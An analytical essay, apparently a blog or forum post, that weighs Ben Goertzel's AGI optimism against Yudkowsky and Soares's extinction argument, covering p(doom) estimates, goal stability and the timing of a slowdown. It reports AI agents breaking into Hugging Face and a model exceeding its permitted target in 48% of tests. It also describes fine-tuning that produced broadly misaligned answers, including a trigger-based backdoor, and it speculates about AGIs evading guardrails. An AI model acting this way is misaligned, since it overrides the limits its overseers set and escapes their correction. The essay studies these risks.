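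This is a good answer for real aliens, but an AI that has learned from human writing is less alien. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might keep drives vaguely related to human concepts. They don't find this reassuring, because most partial versions of caring would still end badly. For instance, an AI that valued being thanked might manufacture thanks without keeping any people alive. Nobody knows how distorted an AI's concern for people could be and still let them survive, and much of the disagreement about doom depends on the answer.

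### Three claims about orthogonality

In his essay, Goertzel argues that LLMs have already shown that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal. He grants that in theory someone could pair any level of intelligence with any stupid goal, but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. In 2026 he told Shapira that the orthogonality thesis was "very dishonest and misleading". Shapira responded by separating three claims that are easy to confuse:

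- An extremely intelligent AI with terrible values is possible.
- Such AIs are common among the possible ones.
- People will build one.

Goertzel said the claim about possibility was probably true, but he was less sure how common such AIs are. He thought the only question that mattered was what people will build. A superintelligence with a ridiculous goal seemed to him very unlikely in any realistic situation, because a mind's goals are interwoven with the rest of it. Yet he agreed with Shapira that people racing for profit or power could produce a permanently immoral superintelligence, so his optimism depends on who builds it.

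Yudkowsky and Soares use the thesis only to make a claim about what is possible. They imagine a mind that could work out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes if somebody paid it enough. Another mind could have the same calculations connected directly to its actions and make the cubes without payment. It could pass a written ethics exam without the answers influencing what it did. They use the example to answer the intuition that a smart enough machine would drop a stupid goal, which Goertzel had about Mickey Mouse in 2012. They add that none of this shows how easy or hard it is to give an AI any particular goal.

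"Dishonest" is therefore unfair to the book, though other people do stretch the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the modest claim about possibility but then reason as though intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The book instead bases its claim that bad goals are likely on its account of gradient descent. To win the argument about orthogonality in practice, Goertzel would have to show that this account is wrong.

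### Does intelligence bring compassion?

Goertzel offers some evidence that intelligence and good values go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms, and also more compassionate. Humans extend their compassion further than most mammals, which he attributes to a greater ability to empathise with creatures unlike themselves. He sees a limited version of this in LLMs, since developers can use training to influence how they behave.

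The animal comparison is weak. Mammals also nurse their young, so their warmth may come from parenting instead of intelligence. Octopuses are clever, but they mostly live alone and aren't known for compassion.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another origin for human empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*. Early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. These simulations affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI has no humanlike brain to start from, so it must learn about people some other way. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, they accept that some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but think this comes from what those people already value. An AI that wanted only cubes would have no reason to become kinder, because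 that wouldn't help it make more of them.

They call their story about empathy oversimplified, and it may fit LLMs badly. An LLM first learns to predict human writing, and developers then train it to act as one character, a helpful assistant. Humans use themselves to understand others, while an LLM might do something like the reverse and form its character largely from what it has learned about people. It is unknown whether the result includes any real concern for others.

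Goertzel doesn't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI kind. He told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty.

Experiments on current models give a more direct test. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user wasn't warned about. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect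 that the model picked up the apparent intent behind the code.

The result supports Goertzel's view that values are interwoven with the rest of a mind, since a narrow change in training altered the model's behavior broadly. It doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings compassion, because misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. More capable models might also generalize more broadly from good examples, as Goertzel would hope, but the experiment with secure code couldn't show this because GPT-4o already gave no misaligned answers.

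The experiment also supports the book's claim that trainers don't know what they are instilling, since the spread surprised the researchers. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

Some evidence suggests that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary LLMs with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in six economic games about cooperation and punishment. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. This is only weak evidence against Goertzel's view, because keeping money in a game is very different from harming people, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

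A 2026 result from OpenAI, however, is strong evidence for Goertzel's point that training can influence values, or at least behavior. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the newer model of that name did so 0% of the time. But OpenAI knew to test for this fault because an earlier incident had exposed it. With a superintelligence, people might discover a new fault only when it was too late to fix.

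### Can warnings of doom make things worse?

Goertzel calls the book wrong and counterproductive. He thinks stopping AGI is nearly impossible, so frightening people will either drive the work underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or lead to regulation that puts a small elite in charge. He also thinks that if people who care about safety come to believe beneficial AGI is impossible, they will leave the field to people who don't care, making the disaster the book predicts more likely.

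He also thinks talk of extinction distracts from the dangerous period between early AGI and superintelligence. Automation could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and many countries couldn't afford a basic income for people put out of work. He fears terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and expects an AGI developed in such a world to turn out badly. But these are dangers to worry about in addition to extinction, and they make a catastrophe more likely.

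Driving AI underground would be difficult at present, because training a leading model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. Methods that need less hardware would make it easier. Goertzel told Shapira that he hopes for software that can use the processors in everyone's phones and laptops, and a ban on that would be much harder to enforce.

Goertzel's fear of an elite is well founded if governments restrict AI but let a few companies or agencies continue. It applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that everyone stop, since nobody would then have a superintelligence to control. But governments would still need enough power to enforce the halt, and they could abuse it.

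Yudkowsky and Soares share part of the worry about self-fulfilling prophecies. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they criticise the habit of giving a single p(doom), because a high number may mean either that the world can't prevent a catastrophe or that it can but won't. If listeners assume the first when most people mean the second, they may give up on averting a preventable disaster. Goertzel fears that the warnings will discourage people from building AGI well, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear that fatalism will discourage people from stopping it. Neither side gives evidence of how people respond, and a warning's bad effects wouldn't make it false.

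### How far do they really disagree?

Goertzel's essay accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out in the comments that they make this claim in the book only about superintelligence built with something like current technology. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Human Values Are Contingent* that getting AI to want the right things doesn't seem theoretically impossible, and that researchers with many decades and unlimited retries would probably find ways to make the problem more solvable.

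The same reader agreed with Goertzel about LLMs, putting the chance of any LLM-based system ever reaching reliable human-level AGI at 1%. The reader also agreed with the book about alignment, suspecting that nobody could align neural networks well enough for AGI because developers grow them. These views are compatible. Goertzel told Shapira that a beneficial AGI needs motivation at its core, not "a shallow agentic wrapper around a next token predictor", and that the mainstream industry isn't building AI the way he recommends. He and Yudkowsky both distrust the industry's methods, but Goertzel also doubts that those methods will lead to AGI.

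It is less clear that Hyperon escapes the book's condition. People write its logic engine, but training still sets the numbers in its neural networks, whether by backpropagation or predictive coding. Its early agent, OmegaCLAW, relies on an ordinary LLM and can rewrite its own code, so it may not remain the program its developers wrote. The condition also covers present understanding, so a new architecture helps only if its builders know how to give it good goals. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira in 2026, his team hadn't yet added the motivational system that was supposed to make OmegaCLAW compassionate.

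Goertzel expects to learn how to do this by combining theory with experiments on systems too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons may not carry over to a superintelligence, and that people won't get unlimited attempts. Goertzel himself expects AI to go from human-level to significantly superhuman in six to twelve months, which doesn't leave time for many attempts.

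## The number Goertzel gave in 2026 and what it rests on

Goertzel gave his figure of π percent in the debate that Liron Shapira released on 19 May 2026, according to the episode list at Play Podcasts. He told Shapira that nobody has a rational way to estimate p(doom) and that π is a very nice number.

His answer comes to about 3.14%, or 1 in 32, but he didn't base it on a forecast. Goertzel didn't say what would count as doom, or by when. Shapira tried to get a firmer answer by offering a figure of under 0.01%, which he attributed to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Goertzel said this might be reasonable, though it struck him as optimistic about geopolitics. If he had calculated the 3.14%, he would be unlikely to accept that a figure 300 times smaller might be reasonable.

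*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises its author's estimate fivefold from 3.38%, a figure very close to Goertzel's that the author had argued for about a year earlier. So even a reasoned estimate can be unstable, but the author can at least tell from the reasons when to change it. Goertzel gave no reasons for π percent in particular, so no news could show that it should have been 1% or 10%.

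Other people's figures vary widely. Most of those below appear in two 2026 Axios articles, *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Shapira gives his own figure in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | doom, no date given |
| Liron Shapira | about 50% | AI kills everyone within our lifetimes |
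| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | doom, no date given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within ten years |
| Ben Goertzel | about 3.14% | doom, no date given |

As Axios points out, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Amodei's 25% could therefore include outcomes in which most people survive. The missing date matters less in Goertzel's case because he expects superintelligence by the early 2030s, so most of the risk he has in mind should fall within Hubinger's ten years. If he means extinction, his number is less than a third of Hubinger's.

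Hinton agrees with Goertzel that all these numbers are unreliable, and told CNN that anyone who gives one is making a wild guess. But not knowing the probability is no reason to prefer a low guess to a high one. And π percent, about 1 in 32, is low only by the standards of this debate, since few people would board an aircraft with that chance of catastrophe. Axios makes a similar comparison for a 10% estimate, likening it to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

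### The risk without AGI

Goertzel cares more about how the risk with AGI compares with the risk without it. Without AGI, he argued, people would still have nuclear weapons, and soon advanced bioweapons and nanotechnology, with warlike leaders in charge of major countries. He mentioned a conflict over Taiwan that turns into global thermonuclear war, and weapons that scientists might invent by 2040 with the help of a later version of ChatGPT. Shapira asked whether the chance of civilisation going catastrophically wrong by 2100 was at least 10%. Goertzel said he didn't know whether the chance of world destruction was 20% or 80%, called trying to estimate it a fool's game, and added that a calculation wouldn't change anything he does.

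It probably should. Shapira explained that even very dangerous AI could be worth trying if catastrophe is coming anyway, whereas a civilisation that will probably survive the century can proceed carefully.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that AGI, when it arrives, either kills everyone or puts an end to all the other risks. Say also that those other risks add up to 10% by 2100 and stay constant over the 74 years from 2026. The risk in each year is then

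1 − 0.9^(1/74) ≈ 0.14%,

and a two-year delay exposes humanity to about 0.28 percentage points of extra risk. If the risk from AI is 3.14%, the delay improves the odds of survival as long as it brings that risk below about 2.86%, which is a cut of roughly a tenth. A low p(doom) is therefore not enough to justify speed. Someone who accepts π percent should still want to wait if two years of safety work would make AGI a tenth less dangerous.

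If the other risks are 20%, the delay adds 0.6 percentage points of risk, so it has to cut the AI risk by about a fifth to be worthwhile. If they are 80%, it adds 4.3 points, which is more than the whole AI risk, so no amount of safety work could make the delay worthwhile. Goertzel declined to choose between 20% and 80%, although the case for waiting is strong only at the lower figure.

The example overstates the case for speed in one way. Most wars and plagues would leave survivors, so they are less likely to cause extinction than catastrophe. Goertzel's other risks also aren't independent of AI. They include a chatbot that helps people design weapons and, he suggests, AI well below the human level that could kill everybody if someone connected buggy code to the US military's systems. Faster AI research would bring both closer. But a delay achieves little if only the careful developers observe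 it, or if nobody uses the time.

Goertzel also favors speed because AGI could save lives. Shapira read him a line from the 2010 post, where Goertzel wrote that avoiding beneficial AGI over speculative concerns means "you're killing my grandma". This argument is stronger than it sounds, because about 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent all those deaths, then during a two-year delay 120 million people would die who could have been saved, about 1.5% of everyone alive. To make up for that as well, the delay would have to cut the AI risk by about 1.7 percentage points, more than half of π percent. But this counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, so anyone who gives those generations much weight will again find that a small cut in risk justifies the delay.

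### Between AGI and superintelligence

Goertzel divides the future into the years before human-level AGI, the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and everything after. He thinks the transition carries the greatest risk of both suffering and extinction, because the AIs will then be about as clever as people or slightly cleverer, and many people will be trying to control them for their own purposes. He fears that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin will each use an early AGI against the others. He would like an AGI to be cautious about upgrading itself, but in an arms race each side would push its AI to modify itself faster than the other's. He would welcome a rational, democratic world government that set the pace for everyone, but he sees no prospect of one in the next few years.

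Goertzel is more afraid of an AI controlled by the wrong people than of one that nobody controls, which is Yudkowsky's central fear. He expects things to get safer once superintelligences run themselves, but admits that nobody can rationally know what a society of them would be like. He suggested that it might notice other minds that humans have been too dumb to see, perhaps in the radiation from black holes. His relative calm about what happens after superintelligence arrives is therefore also an intuition.

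People may not agree on when the most dangerous period begins. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an organisation that Goertzel leads, notes that neither man named a definition or a test. It reports that on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If Huang is right, the period Goertzel considers most dangerous has already started, and by Goertzel's timetable AI will be significantly superhuman within a year of that start.

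### Would a kind AGI stay kind?

Goertzel's hopes for the later period depend partly on mathematics. He told Shapira he had a "reasonably rigorous" argument that an AGI that is already compassionate, and built in the right way, will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. The argument applies above some threshold of capability, and he has nothing comparable for an AGI barely at the human level or for a hostile one becoming compassionate.

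Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, sets out an earlier version of this approach. A metagoal is a goal about how the AI may change its goals. The paper looks for metagoals that lead to a fixed point, a state that a process leaves unchanged. Its simplest tool is the contraction mapping theorem. A rule F is a contraction if it always brings two starting points closer together by at least some constant factor:

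d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), with c < 1.

Here d is the distance between two points. For example, repeating the rule "halve the number and add 1" from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on toward 2. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and also approaches 2. By the theorem, every contraction on a suitable space has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the rule leads there. In Goertzel's version, x is a probability distribution over the states the AGI might be in, and F describes how that distribution changes as the AGI runs and modifies itself. If the metagoal makes F a contraction, the AGI settles into a pattern in which its goals hardly change.

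The theorem does not guarantee that the fixed point is a kind AGI. If one contraction governed every possible AGI, a kind one and a cruel one would converge to the same fixed point. Goertzel needs a rule that keeps kind systems inside a region of kind systems. He described such a region to Shapira as a basin of compassionate AGIs from which a system would "converge to something nice". Builders would still have to find that basin and put the first AGI in it.

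Goertzel also proposes a looser metagoal, "moderated goal evolution", which lets goals change but only gradually. This limits how fast goals can change but not how far. An AGI whose goals may move 1% of the way from kindness to indifference with each rewrite can become completely indifferent in a hundred rewrites.

The paper says nobody will fully solve the problem in any general and realistic way, and it only sketches its proofs. It rejects the usual safeguards much more firmly. Goertzel doesn't think unchangeable code or guardrails will hold at the human level or beyond, because an AGI could work around them or bribe somebody to remove them. He also doesn't expect AIs that watch one another to behave well unless they have good motives to begin with, even in the decentralized network he favors.

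A superintelligence could more easily keep its goals stable because it could simulate the effects of a change to itself before making it. Goertzel imagined altering his own hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, after first simulating how Earth would fare with the altered version of him. A human-level AGI couldn't run such a simulation, and proving anything about its goals would require a formal model of the human world, which nobody has. His best argument for stable goals therefore applies after the period he considers most dangerous.

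In the livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, three days after the debate, Shapira agreed that the goals of a very capable AI will tend to become stable. An agent can foresee that it will get less of what it wants if it stops wanting it, so it has a reason to protect its goals. But he thought the goals would probably be bad. When his producer asked why, Shapira relied on the premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody has the tools to make an AI converge on good goals. Without the book's argument about training, that premise doesn't show that bad goals are probable. Still, Goertzel's mathematics doesn't provide the tools either, and stability would also preserve bad goals if the AI started with them.

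### Raising an AGI

Goertzel would raise an AGI like a child to give it a good start. He has five children, and said that bringing up a child to be warm and compassionate isn't that hard, though success isn't guaranteed. He called his three adult children "pretty nice people". Shapira objected that it's hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in.

Goertzel conceded that the capacity is built in, and said that a loving upbringing brings it out. AGI builders would have to supply the capacity by designing a motivational system with compassion among its top goals, and then raise the AGI by working with it on useful projects. He thought this would be about as hard as major engineering achievements, and that finding the money would be a separate problem.

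The concession removes most of the reassurance the analogy offers. Parents don't have to design a child's capacity for compassion, and nobody has yet designed one for a machine. Parents also have many years in which the child is weaker than they are, whereas Goertzel expects an AGI to surpass its teachers in months.

His team's experiments are at a much earlier stage. When OmegaCLAW misreads a user or disables itself, the researchers have to rein it in and reboot it. Goertzel isn't alarmed, because such agents aren't clever enough to be dangerous. Testing changes on a clone beforehand catches any that break the agent, but it could miss one that makes the agent care slightly less about people while still working well.

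Shapira asked when Goertzel's project would begin to give up some capability for better alignment. Goertzel said it hadn't reached that point. He planned to add the motivational system by the end of the summer and start experimenting with it in the fall. He also said that OmegaCLAW was interesting partly because it was on the internet, and that a similar system in a box with limited data was much less interesting, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about early AGIs while keeping them contained.

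### Doubling the speed

Even so, Goertzel would turn a dial that doubled the speed of all AI research. He told Shapira that he would prefer a better dial, because so much depends on who builds the AI, but he was counting on his own group to reach AGI first.

That expectation doesn't support the choice. If everyone goes twice as fast, the order of arrival stays the same and the winner's lead shrinks. Suppose Goertzel's group would reach AGI in three years and its nearest rival in four. Turning the dial would shorten those times to eighteen months and two years, reducing the lead from twelve months to six. Goertzel would need that lead to let his AGI upgrade itself cautiously. And if he is wrong about coming first, the people he fears would get AGI sooner.

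### The reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post had more than 110 million views. Soon afterwards, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei takes Goertzel's argument about lives seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still concluded that capabilities were improving too fast.

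Goertzel (2026) replied on 14 September in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He still called the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "extremely incorrect", but he found a good deal of the new warnings reasonable and noted that they came from practical people who work on real AI systems. He agreed that the risks are real, that much is uncertain, and that people are developing AI without adequate care. The lack of care matters most because his optimism depends on people building AGI well.

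Goertzel's main complaint is that sincere worry in the industry is mixed with self-interest and elitism, which he says is also true of himself to some extent. According to Axios, Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, so it is fair to be suspicious of its motives. But neither that interest nor Goertzel's own stake in decentralised AI shows that the warning or his reply to it is wrong.

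Goertzel goes on to describe evil as something that happens to systems when their drive to preserve themselves or their drive to outgrow themselves gets out of balance. These systems include companies, nations, and groups of people and AIs working together. He therefore rejects the idea that safety means getting AGI into the right hands. This is hard to reconcile with his answer about the dial, where he took comfort in his own group arriving first. His account of evil also gives him a reason to worry about a well-raised AGI. He writes that the usual cause of imbalance is a struggle with other systems over limited resources, and an arms race between early AGIs would be such a struggle.
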